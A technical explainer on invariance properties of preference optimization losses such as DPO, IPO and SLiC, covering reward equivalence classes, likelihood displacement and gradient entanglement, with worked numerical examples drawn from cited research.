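# Invariance to shift, scale, sign, length and reference in preference optimization losses

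## What a preference loss measures and what it can ignore

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or machine rater has marked as better. Training lowers a *preference loss*, a number that depends on the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The best-known preference loss is that of direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. Its many variants differ largely in which changes affect the loss. Some losses stay the same when every response to a prompt gets the same bonus to its score. Lengthening a response changes some losses a great deal and others hardly at all.

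A loss is *invariant* to a change if the change does not affect its value. Invariance can be good or bad, depending on whether the change matters to what is being measured. A bathroom scale should give the same reading whichever way a person faces, but a different one if they pick up a suitcase. For preference losses, it is less obvious which changes should affect the result.

### Probabilities, pairs and rewards

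A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it, is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y a response of T tokens, and π the model, which this literature calls a *policy*. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so people take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability of about −4.6. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so an extra token can't raise the total, and long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, however good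 they are.

Preference data consist of triples: a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. One dataset in the original DPO experiments held 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label for the better one. To learn from such labels one needs some assumption about how they come about, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, shows the step that makes this convenient for machine learning. Write each strength as eʳ, where the *reward* r can be any real number, and the model becomes

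P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A *link function* turns a difference in reward into a probability. The link function here is the logistic function σ, which gives a probability of 50% for a difference of 0, 73% for a difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2. Rewards of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as rewards of 1 and 0, because both pairs differ by 1.

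Most preference losses use a reward function, which gives each response a single number and so puts all responses in one ranking. No reward function can therefore represent a rater who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. *SquareχPO* (2025) describes a general preference model that drops the reward and can represent such cycles.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that DPO set out to simplify, uses the reward in two stages. It first fits a reward function to the labels by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the pairs. Then it trains the language model to

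maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over responses that the model itself generates. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The *reference policy* π_ref is a fixed model, usually the checkpoint from which training starts, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. The reward function is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and a model that maximizes reward without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

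### From reward to loss: how DPO follows

The second stage of RLHF takes a lot of compute because the model has to keep generating text while it trains. Rafailov and colleagues showed in four steps of algebra how to skip it.

**The optimal policy.** Divide the objective by −β. Maximizing it is now the same as minimizing the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β. Those two pieces combine into the logarithm of a single ratio, with π on top and π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) below. The lower part need not sum to one over all responses, so divide it by its sum, the *partition function* Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). What remains is a KL divergence between π and a proper probability distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence the best policy for the reward r is

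π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The resulting policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

**Solving for the reward.** Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

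r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

**Substitution.** Put this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model, once for each response in the pair.

**Cancellation.** Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. The intractable sum is gone. Writing the model in training, π, in place of π_r and taking the negative log-probability of the labels yields the DPO loss for one pair:

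−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plays the part of the reward, and the literature calls it the *implicit reward*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and rewards 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and let β be 1. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1. These sum to Z = 2, so the optimal policy assigns the responses probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The implicit rewards are −0.69, 0 and 0.69. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, or 0.69, so the differences between rewards are unchanged.

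The algebra is exact under the assumptions that labels follow Bradley–Terry, the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, and the model can represent any distribution over responses.

### The margin

Many preference losses share one skeleton. A *score* s(x, y) attaches a number to each response, and the loss is some function f of the difference between the two scores:

loss = average of f(m), where m = s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)

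The difference m is the *margin*. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, take DPO's implicit reward as the score and recover several existing methods by varying only f. The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) gives DPO, the squared loss (m − 1)² gives IPO, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) gives SLiC. *AMaPO* (2025) also uses the reward margin to write DPO-style losses in a common form. The choice of f matters most at large margins. At a margin of 3, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.05, but the squared loss is 4 because it penalizes margins above its target of 1.

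The score can vary too. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives SLiC's published loss. That loss scores a response by its plain log-probability, with no reference policy, and adds a separate term that raises the probability of a good response. So the SLiC in Tang and colleagues' list uses the original f but a different score. RRHF, another early method, divides the log-probability by the length of the response.

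Razin and colleagues use a slightly different version of the skeleton, in which f takes the difference of plain log-probabilities and may vary from pair to pair. This version also covers DPO, because the reference policy is fixed and adds a constant to the margin for any given pair, which that pair's f can include.

All of these losses are *pairwise*, meaning they depend only on the margin. A *pointwise* loss instead compares each response's score with a fixed value, its *zero point*, and does not fit the skeleton.

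### The changes in question

| Change | What happens | Effect on the margin m |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level shift | All responses to a prompt gain the same constant c(x) in score | None |
| Positive rescaling | Every score becomes a times as large, with a > 0 | m becomes a·m |
| Label swap | The chosen and rejected responses trade places | m becomes −m |
| Change of length | A response gains or loses tokens | Depends on how the score combines tokens |
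| Change of reference policy | Another model takes the place of π_ref | A fixed amount per pair, if the score uses a reference |
| Reparameterization | The reward, the policy's dependence on it, or the model's parameters take another form | Depends on which of these changes |

In a prompt-level shift, the constant can differ between prompts because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

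Positive rescaling multiplies the score by a positive constant before f is applied, which is different from multiplying the loss by a constant.

A preference loss should not be fully invariant to a label swap, because it would then not depend on which response the rater preferred. Tang and colleagues rule out this invariance with the mild condition that f slopes downward at a margin of zero, where a smooth function with f(m) = f(−m) is flat. The condition does not determine how much a swap changes the loss. For the logistic loss, swapping the labels raises the loss by exactly m.

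Changing the length of a response changes the response itself and affects its score only indirectly. If two responses have 100 and 200 tokens, and every token has log-probability −1, their scores are −100 and −200 when the log-probabilities are summed, but both are −1 when they are averaged over tokens.

Changing the reference policy shifts the DPO margin by an amount that depends on the relative probabilities the old and new references assign to the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the old reference assigns both responses the same probability, and the new one makes the chosen response ten times as likely as the rejected one. The margin then drops by β · log 10, or about 2.3β, even though the model being trained has not changed.

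"Reparameterization" can mean three things. The first is a monotone change of the reward, which keeps the order of responses but can change the gaps between their rewards. Cubing rewards of 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 1 and 8, which raises the Bradley–Terry probability that the best response beats the second best from 73% to 99.9%. Positive rescaling is a special case that keeps the gaps in proportion. The second is a change in the map from reward to policy, where another formula replaces π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z and the same reward gives a different policy. The third changes only the parameters, for example by training φ = θ/2 instead of a model parameter θ. The same policies are still available, but the parameter values that produce them are different.

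### Value, minimizer and path

Saying that a change "makes no difference" to a loss can mean three things. The *value* may be the same for every model. The *minimizer*, the model with the lowest loss, may be the same even if the value changes. Or the *gradient path* may be the same, so that training from the same checkpoint passes through the same sequence of models.

If a transformation leaves a loss's value unchanged at every parameter setting, it also leaves the gradient, the minimizer and the optimization path unchanged. A prompt-level shift in a pairwise loss is an example. The converse is false, since adding 3 to a loss changes its value everywhere but doesn't affect the gradient, the minimizer or the path.

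Multiplying a loss by ten changes its value but not its minimizer, because whichever model had the lowest loss still has it. Whether the path of training changes depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so its steps become ten times as large, as if the learning rate had been raised tenfold. The larger steps can make training fail. With the loss θ² and a learning rate of 0.3, each step takes θ to 0.4θ, and training converges to zero. With 10θ² and the same learning rate, each step takes θ to −5θ, and training diverges even though the minimizer is still zero.

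Most language models train with Adam or a relative of it, and there the story is different. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep running averages of the gradient and of its square, and set each step to

learning rate × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

With ε at zero, multiplying the gradient by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's update by ten, so the factor cancels. *Unit Scaling* (2023) extends this from a single step to the whole training run. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) says the updates match the learning rate "regardless of the gradient scale". In practice ε is a small positive number, 10⁻⁸ by default, so the steps are only nearly the same. For a steady gradient of 0.001, the difference is negligible. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, the original step is half the learning rate, and multiplying the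 loss by ten raises it to about 91%. Rafailov and colleagues ran their DPO experiments with RMSprop, an older relative of Adam that also rescales the gradient by its recent size, so much the same applies to those experiments.

The example works only if the factor multiplies the whole objective. SLiC's published loss adds another term to the hinge, so multiplying only the hinge by ten changes the balance between the two terms and can move the minimizer. A factor inside f, such as a tenfold increase in β in DPO, changes how the loss depends on the policy, not just the loss's size.

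Switching from θ to φ = θ/2 gives the opposite pattern. Every policy keeps the same loss, so the best policy is unchanged. But gradient descent on φ moves θ four times as far per step, because the gradient is twice as large and any change in φ changes θ by twice as much. Adam normalizes the gradient's scale, so it moves θ only twice as far.

Most theorems about preference losses concern the minimizer. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss of the form f(m) is also the KL-regularized optimum for a reward function that minimizes the same f on reward differences. The theorem does not cover how training reaches that policy. A minimizer also does not always exist. If raters always prefer one response of a pair, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

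### Why invariance is a criterion at all

Work on reward learning in general explains why invariance matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is unlimited. This ambiguity, as the paper calls it, is harmless if all the reward functions that fit always lead to the same result, such as the same trained policy. A loss can then safely ignore the differences between them. If the results can differ, the choice between the reward functions has to be based on something other than the data.

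A preference loss can ignore a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt. Under Bradley–Terry, labels depend only on differences in reward, so the constant can't be inferred from any number of labels. The KL-regularized optimum doesn't depend on it either. In the toy case, adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies Z by e⁵ but leaves the optimal policy at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

The scale of the rewards affects the KL-regularized policy, even though it doesn't change which response is best. In the toy case, doubling every reward raises the third response's probability from 50% to 73%. Whether the scale can be inferred from the data depends on how noisy the raters are. A perfectly consistent rater picks the better response every time, whether the gap in reward is 0.1 or 10, so their choices show only the order. If a rater errs as Bradley–Terry describes, the error rate shows the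 size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons can carry more information than noiseless ones, but add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. In the dialogue data, each pair has only one label.

Length is a different problem, because the data may well contain a preference that nobody wants the model to learn. When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries under a simple prompt, it favoured longer and more repetitive ones than people did. A loss that reproduced those labels faithfully would pass that bias on to the model, so someone has to decide what the labels are for.

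The framework also assumes unlimited data and raters who behave as its model of them predicts, and it was presented with the caveat that neither holds in practice. Real training uses a finite set of pairs and usually stops well short of any minimum, so the final model depends on the optimization path as well as on the minimizer. The labels also specify only how the chosen response compares with the rejected one, not how probable it should be. The chosen response's log-probability can fall from −10 to −50, making it far less likely to be sampled, while the loss decreases, provided the rejected response's log-probability falls further. Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*.

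## DPO and the constant it cannot see

Likelihood displacement is possible because the DPO loss does not change when the same constant is added to the log-probabilities of both responses. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a closely related constant is harmless, but their proof concerns a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt, and a preference dataset covers only a few of those responses.

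### Equivalent rewards

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ *equivalent* if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = c(x). For a prompt with three possible responses, rewards of (0, 1, 3) and (5, 6, 8) are equivalent, but (0, 1, 4) is not equivalent to either.

Equivalent rewards predict the same Bradley–Terry preferences, since c(x) cancels within a pair. The same holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses. Statisticians usually fix the constant by adding a condition, such as requiring the rewards to average zero.

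Two reward functions that differ only by a term c(x) also lead to the same optimal policy. Adding c(x) to every reward raises every policy's average reward by c(x) and does not change the KL penalty, so the best policy stays the same.

By the theorem that follows from these two lemmas, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class gives β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), by the formula for r in terms of its optimal policy π_r. The result is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can.

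Each class of rewards that differ only by a function c(x) of the prompt contains only one implicit reward. An implicit reward must satisfy Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1, because the terms of this sum are the policy's probabilities. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the sum by exp(c(x)/β), which breaks the condition unless c(x) is zero.

None of this requires a reference policy. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) contains the same argument for scores of the form β log π(y|x), with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the theorem to per-token rewards, where the classes are larger. One can pick any function Φ of the text so far and add its change at each token to that token's reward. Over a whole response, these changes sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero for every finished response, this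 sum depends only on the prompt, so preferences between complete responses stay the same.

### Two policies with the same loss

Adding the same constant to only the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses changes the policy but not the DPO loss. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this *likelihood underdetermination*, meaning that the loss determines the difference between the two log-probabilities but not their levels.

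Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A rater has preferred A to B, and nobody has rated C. Let β be 1.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unlabelled) | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 |
| High policy | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 2.303 | 0.095 |
| Low policy | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 2.303 | 0.095 |

Relative to the reference, the high policy doubles the probability of A and cuts that of B to a fifth, so the margin is log 2 − log(1/5) = log 10. The low policy cuts A to a tenth and B to a hundredth of their reference probabilities, so its margin is also log 10. Moving from the high policy to the low one subtracts log 20, about 3, from the log-probabilities of both labelled responses and gives the freed probability to C.

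These two points lie on a line of policies (10t, t, 1 − 11t), with t between 0 and 1/11, that all have the same loss. A is below its reference probability whenever t is less than 0.04. If the rater preferred A in 10 out of 11 comparisons, all of these policies would minimize the average DPO loss. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *C2-DPO* that there are two probabilities to learn and only one equation. They show that the same is true for IPO and for cDPO, a version of DPO that allows for noisy labels.

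DPO also gives updates the same weight at the two policies that differ from the reference. It weights the update from each pair by β · σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the reference policy and 1/11 at both of the others. Guo and colleagues point out that this weight approaches zero as the margin grows, whatever the two levels are. They argue that this matters because pretraining and fine-tuning leave both labelled responses far more probable than meaningless text. Forgetting would then tend to lower both probabilities, and once the margin is large, the loss would not push them back up.

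The policy that training reaches depends on how the model's parameters connect the responses. Suppose each response had its own adjustable number and a probability proportional to the exponential of that number. DPO's gradient would raise A's number, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, training would reach a margin of log 10 at about (0.795, 0.079, 0.126), close to the high policy. In such a model, training on this pair could only make A more probable. A language model has no separate number for each response, so an update aimed at A and B also changes C.

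### What a third comparison adds

This is consistent with the theorem, which says that each class of rewards has exactly one implicit reward, and so one policy. The policies on the line have the same loss, but they come from different classes. The implicit rewards are (0.69, −1.61, −0.51) for the high policy and (−2.30, −4.61, 1.56) for the low one. Subtracting the second set from the first gives 3.00, 3.00 and −2.08, whereas equivalent rewards would give the same number three times. The two sets differ in the reward for C relative to the other two responses, which doesn't affect the loss because the rater has never compared C with anything.

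Suppose the rater now compares A with C. The high policy's margin for A over C is 1.20, which corresponds to a 77% chance that the rater prefers A. The low policy's margin is −3.87, which corresponds to a 2% chance. The two policies now have different losses whichever response the rater picks. If the rater picks A, the loss on this pair is 0.26 for the high policy and 3.89 for the low one. If the rater picks C, the losses are 1.47 and 0.02.

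Enough comparisons determine the levels exactly. Say the rater prefers A to B in 10 out of 11 cases and A to C in 10 out of 13. Let a be A's probability divided by its reference probability. The same ratio is then 0.1a for B and 0.3a for C. The reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the policy's probabilities must sum to one, so 0.4a + 0.04a + 0.06a = 1. This gives a = 2, which only the high policy satisfies.

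For n responses, this takes at least n − 1 different comparisons, which must link every response to every other, directly or through a chain. Three responses need only two comparisons. But a model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and a dataset often labels just two responses per prompt.

Guo and colleagues trace the gap between theory and practice to one part of the loss. For a single pair, the DPO loss splits into two terms:

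−log σ(m) = −m/2 + ½[−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)]

The term −m/2 falls as the margin grows, and it is the only term that depends on the label. The bracketed term is smallest at a margin of zero and does not change when the labels are swapped, so it can be applied to any pair of responses, rated or not. Over all pairs, it reaches its minimum only when the policy equals the reference policy. DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it depends on their margins alone.

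Guo and colleagues prove that if the bracketed term covers all pairs and an optimal policy π exists, its ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the same number k for every unlabelled response. The ratio is above k for labelled responses that tend to win their comparisons and below k for those that tend to lose. These ratios average one under the reference policy, so with a single labelled pair, the chosen response, which has the highest ratio, must end above its reference probability. Covering all pairs is impossible in practice, so their method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled responses as one response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. In the example, C already serves as this combined response.

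### A different problem that leads to DPO

The usual derivation of DPO starts from an objective that penalizes changes to the probability of any response. Asadi and colleagues show that the same loss follows from an objective that penalizes only changes to the labelled responses, a set they call S:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), summing over y in S

This objective has a different optimum, but within S the optimal probabilities are still proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). The factor of proportionality is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels as Z(x) did, leaving the DPO loss.

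At the new optimum, labelled responses tend to lose probability. More precisely, if some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high as that of a labelled response y, then the probability of y is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. To see why, imagine moving a little probability between y and the best unlabelled response, whose reward is r̂. Adding probability to the unlabelled response brings in r̂ per unit, with no penalty. Adding it to y brings in r(x, y) minus a penalty of β(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1) per unit. At the optimum the two must be equal, which gives

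π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp((r(x, y) − r̂)/β − 1)

If r̂ is at least r(x, y), the right-hand side is at most 1/e.

In the three-response example, let A and C both have reward 0, let B have reward −log 10, and keep β at 1. The usual RLHF objective has its optimum at (0.625, 0.0625, 0.3125), where A has gained probability. The objective that penalizes only A and B has its optimum at about (0.147, 0.015, 0.838), where A has lost almost two-thirds of its probability to C, which has the same reward. Both policies have a margin of log 10 and a DPO loss of 0.095.

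Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider the condition on rewards mild. It requires only that one unlabelled response be as good as the labelled one, and almost all possible responses are unlabelled. Calling the condition mild seems right for open-ended prompts. The larger limitation is that the result describes the optimum of a particular objective, which DPO training may not reach. The low loss at that optimum is no reason to expect training to end there, since the usual RLHF optimum has the same loss.

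Asadi and colleagues also have evidence that DPO restrains the policy more than their objective would suggest. They trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model, on the preference dataset UltraFeedback with several values of β. They then sampled 32 responses per test prompt from each trained model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference policy. Larger values of β gave smaller divergences, even though the loss doesn't include unlabelled responses. They suggest that DPO does little to push probability towards responses very different from the labelled ones. However, the sum of the chosen and rejected log-ratios still fell steeply during their DPO training.

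The factor of 1/e comes from the KL penalty. Each response contributes a term that depends on t log t, where t is the ratio of the new probability to the old, and this function is smallest at t = 1/e. Pipano and colleagues extend the result to other penalties and recommend functions whose minimum is at 1 or above, such as ½(log t)². These functions remove the automatic fall to 37% but do not guarantee a rise. If the minimum is at exactly 1, then under their bound the labelled response still cannot rise above its reference probability when an unlabelled one is at least as good.

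*C2-DPO* uses a more direct remedy, one version of which adds a multiple of the squared sum of the two log-ratios to the DPO loss. The square is 0.84 for the high policy and 47.7 for the low one, so even a small multiple gives the two policies different losses.

### What one training step does

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, look at training itself and calculate how one gradient step on one pair changes each probability. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and η for the learning rate. For small steps,

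change in π(y⁺|x) ≈ ηβσ(−m) · π(y⁺|x) · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in π(y⁻|x) ≈ ηβσ(−m) · π(y⁻|x) · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The dot product g⁺·g⁻ is large when a change that makes one response more probable does the same for the other. If it exceeds ‖g⁺‖², the chosen response becomes less probable. This can happen only if the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen one's. If the two gradients are identical, they cancel and neither probability changes.

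When the chosen response loses probability, the rejected response does too. The dot product of g⁺ and g⁻ is at most ‖g⁺‖ · ‖g⁻‖, which is less than ‖g⁻‖² when g⁻ is the longer gradient. A small step can therefore raise both probabilities or lower both, but it cannot lower the chosen one while raising the rejected one.

The margin always grows, by an amount proportional to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖². Jian and colleagues also state that the difference between the two probabilities cannot shrink, but their proof fails when the gradients point the same way. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.8, the rejected one has probability 0.001, and the gradients along a single parameter are g⁺ = 1 and g⁻ = 2. The chosen probability then falls 400 times as much as the rejected one, so the difference shrinks even though the ratio grows.

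When both labelled responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Jian and colleagues conclude that most of it goes to whichever other response was already the most probable. Their proof assumes that all the remaining responses have negligible probabilities that barely change, so only that response can gain much. This assumption is doubtful for long answers, because the probability is usually spread over a vast number of wordings.

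They also tried a small experiment with the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and used the five most probable correct ones as chosen responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses. During DPO training, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less so, as intended. But the model's most probable response, which was in neither group, also became more probable.

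### When the lost probability does no harm

A fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless or even correct. The chosen response is one wording among many, and users lose nothing if the model comes to prefer an equally good paraphrase. The fall is correct for a rater who prefers A to B in 10 out of 11 cases and C to A in 98% of cases, because the low policy is then the RLHF optimum to within rounding. At the optimum that Asadi and colleagues describe, all the probability that labelled responses lose goes to the unlabelled responses with the highest reward.

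But the data contain no judgement of those responses, so which of them gain probability depends on how the model generalizes from the labelled pairs. The evidence on this is mixed. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), responses with a similar meaning also became more probable, as the defence requires. With many pairs, however, updates for one pair affected related responses in others, and the paper names this interference as a possible cause of likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues found a harmful case, in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more probable.

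The effect on finished models seems to vary with the task. Jian and colleagues first fine-tuned small models on good answers, then applied either DPO or their own method, which combines DPO with further training to raise the probability of good answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, DPO lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 44.3% to 35.4%, while their method raised it to 49.3%. The accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-1B changed little with DPO, from 50.5% to 49.6%, and rose to 54.4% with their method. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised a larger LLaMA model's win rate, as scored by one automatic judge, from 44.5% to 50.5%, and their method raised it to 55.3%. These results do not isolate the effect of the probability levels, because their method also includes extra supervised training.

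They do fit the idea that the freedom is riskier when most alternatives to the chosen response are wrong. The DPO loss does not depend on whether those alternatives are wrong. In the three-response example, the low policy has a loss of 0.095 whether C is a paraphrase of A or a wrong answer.

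## Preferring "No" to "Never": how the chosen response loses probability

Likelihood displacement can occur even when a model trains on one prompt with two one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues tried this, the chosen word lost probability, and sometimes a word of the opposite meaning gained it. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training pairs, or the fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. But a model with eight billion parameters is unlikely to lack the capacity to learn a single pair, and there are no other pairs to conflict with it.

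### One prompt, one token

The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements about attitudes and behaviour. Each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. Razin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts about whether ends justify means and fine-tuned each model on one-word answers to them. They then picked one prompt at random and trained on it for 100 steps using DPO with β = 0.1. They repeated this ten times for each pair of words, with different prompts, and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

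| Model | Preference | Chosen token's largest fall | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
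| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

"Yes" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but moving probability from "Yes" to " Yes" doesn't change the answer's meaning. Probability moved to the opposite answer in the pairs whose two words already agreed, such as "No" and "Never".

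The first probability in each row is the starting point of the largest fall between any two steps of a run, averaged over the runs, not the probability at the start of training. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps. After 100 steps it had lost most of that gain but was still 0.18 above its value at the start of training. The paper defines displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so this case doesn't seem to count.

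The swing towards "Yes" in the "No" over "Never" runs was also temporary. In the eight runs that OLMo-1B completed without a rise in loss, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. After 25 steps, " no" had gained 0.90, and after 100 steps " no" and " No", both variant spellings of the right answer, had gained about 0.4 each. The early phase still matters because preference training often makes only one pass through a dataset and may stop before any such recovery.

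Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", its probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to almost zero, but OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85 when it was trained to prefer "No" over "Never". Under IPO, OLMo-1B's probability of the chosen response fell from 0.88 to 0.01, nearly the same fall as under DPO, and "Yes" and "Sure" gained probability. Gemma-2B's probability of the chosen response barely changed under IPO.

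### Gradient entanglement

The one-step formulas of Jian and colleagues become simpler for log-probabilities. With g⁺ and g⁻ again standing for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, a small step that raises the margin gives

change in log π(y⁺|x) ∝ ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

change in log π(y⁻|x) ∝ g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 1, ‖g⁻‖² is 4 and g⁺·g⁻ is 1.5. The chosen log-probability falls by 0.5 units and the rejected one by 2.5, so the margin grows by 2 units.

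Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. For DPO there are three cases:

| Dot product g⁺·g⁻ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖g⁺‖² and ‖g⁻‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖g⁺‖² but below ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls |
| Above ‖g⁻‖² but below ‖g⁺‖² | Rises | Rises |

Yuan and colleagues point out that a rise in the probability of both responses can also be a safety problem, because the rejected response may be one the model should never give.

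Text that the two responses share is one reason for a large dot product. Write each gradient as a part from the words that differ, u⁺ or u⁻, plus a part v from the words they share. If v is the same for both, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to

u⁺·(u⁺ − u⁻) + v·(u⁺ − u⁻)

The shared words cancel in the margin but not in this expression. If v is long and points away from u⁺ − u⁻, a step meant to separate the two responses lowers the probability of their shared words, and the probability of the chosen response falls as a result. In a real model, v differs somewhat between the responses because the shared words follow different text in each.

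Other losses weight the two gradients differently. Let d⁺ be the weight with which a loss raises the chosen log-probability and d⁻ the weight with which it lowers the rejected one. The changes are then proportional to d⁺‖g⁺‖² − d⁻(g⁺·g⁻) and d⁺(g⁺·g⁻) − d⁻‖g⁻‖². When the dot product is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise if

g⁺·g⁻ / ‖g⁺‖² ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ ‖g⁻‖² / g⁺·g⁻

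Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call this range the *disentanglement band*. In the numerical example, it runs from 1.5 to 2.67. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses lose probability.

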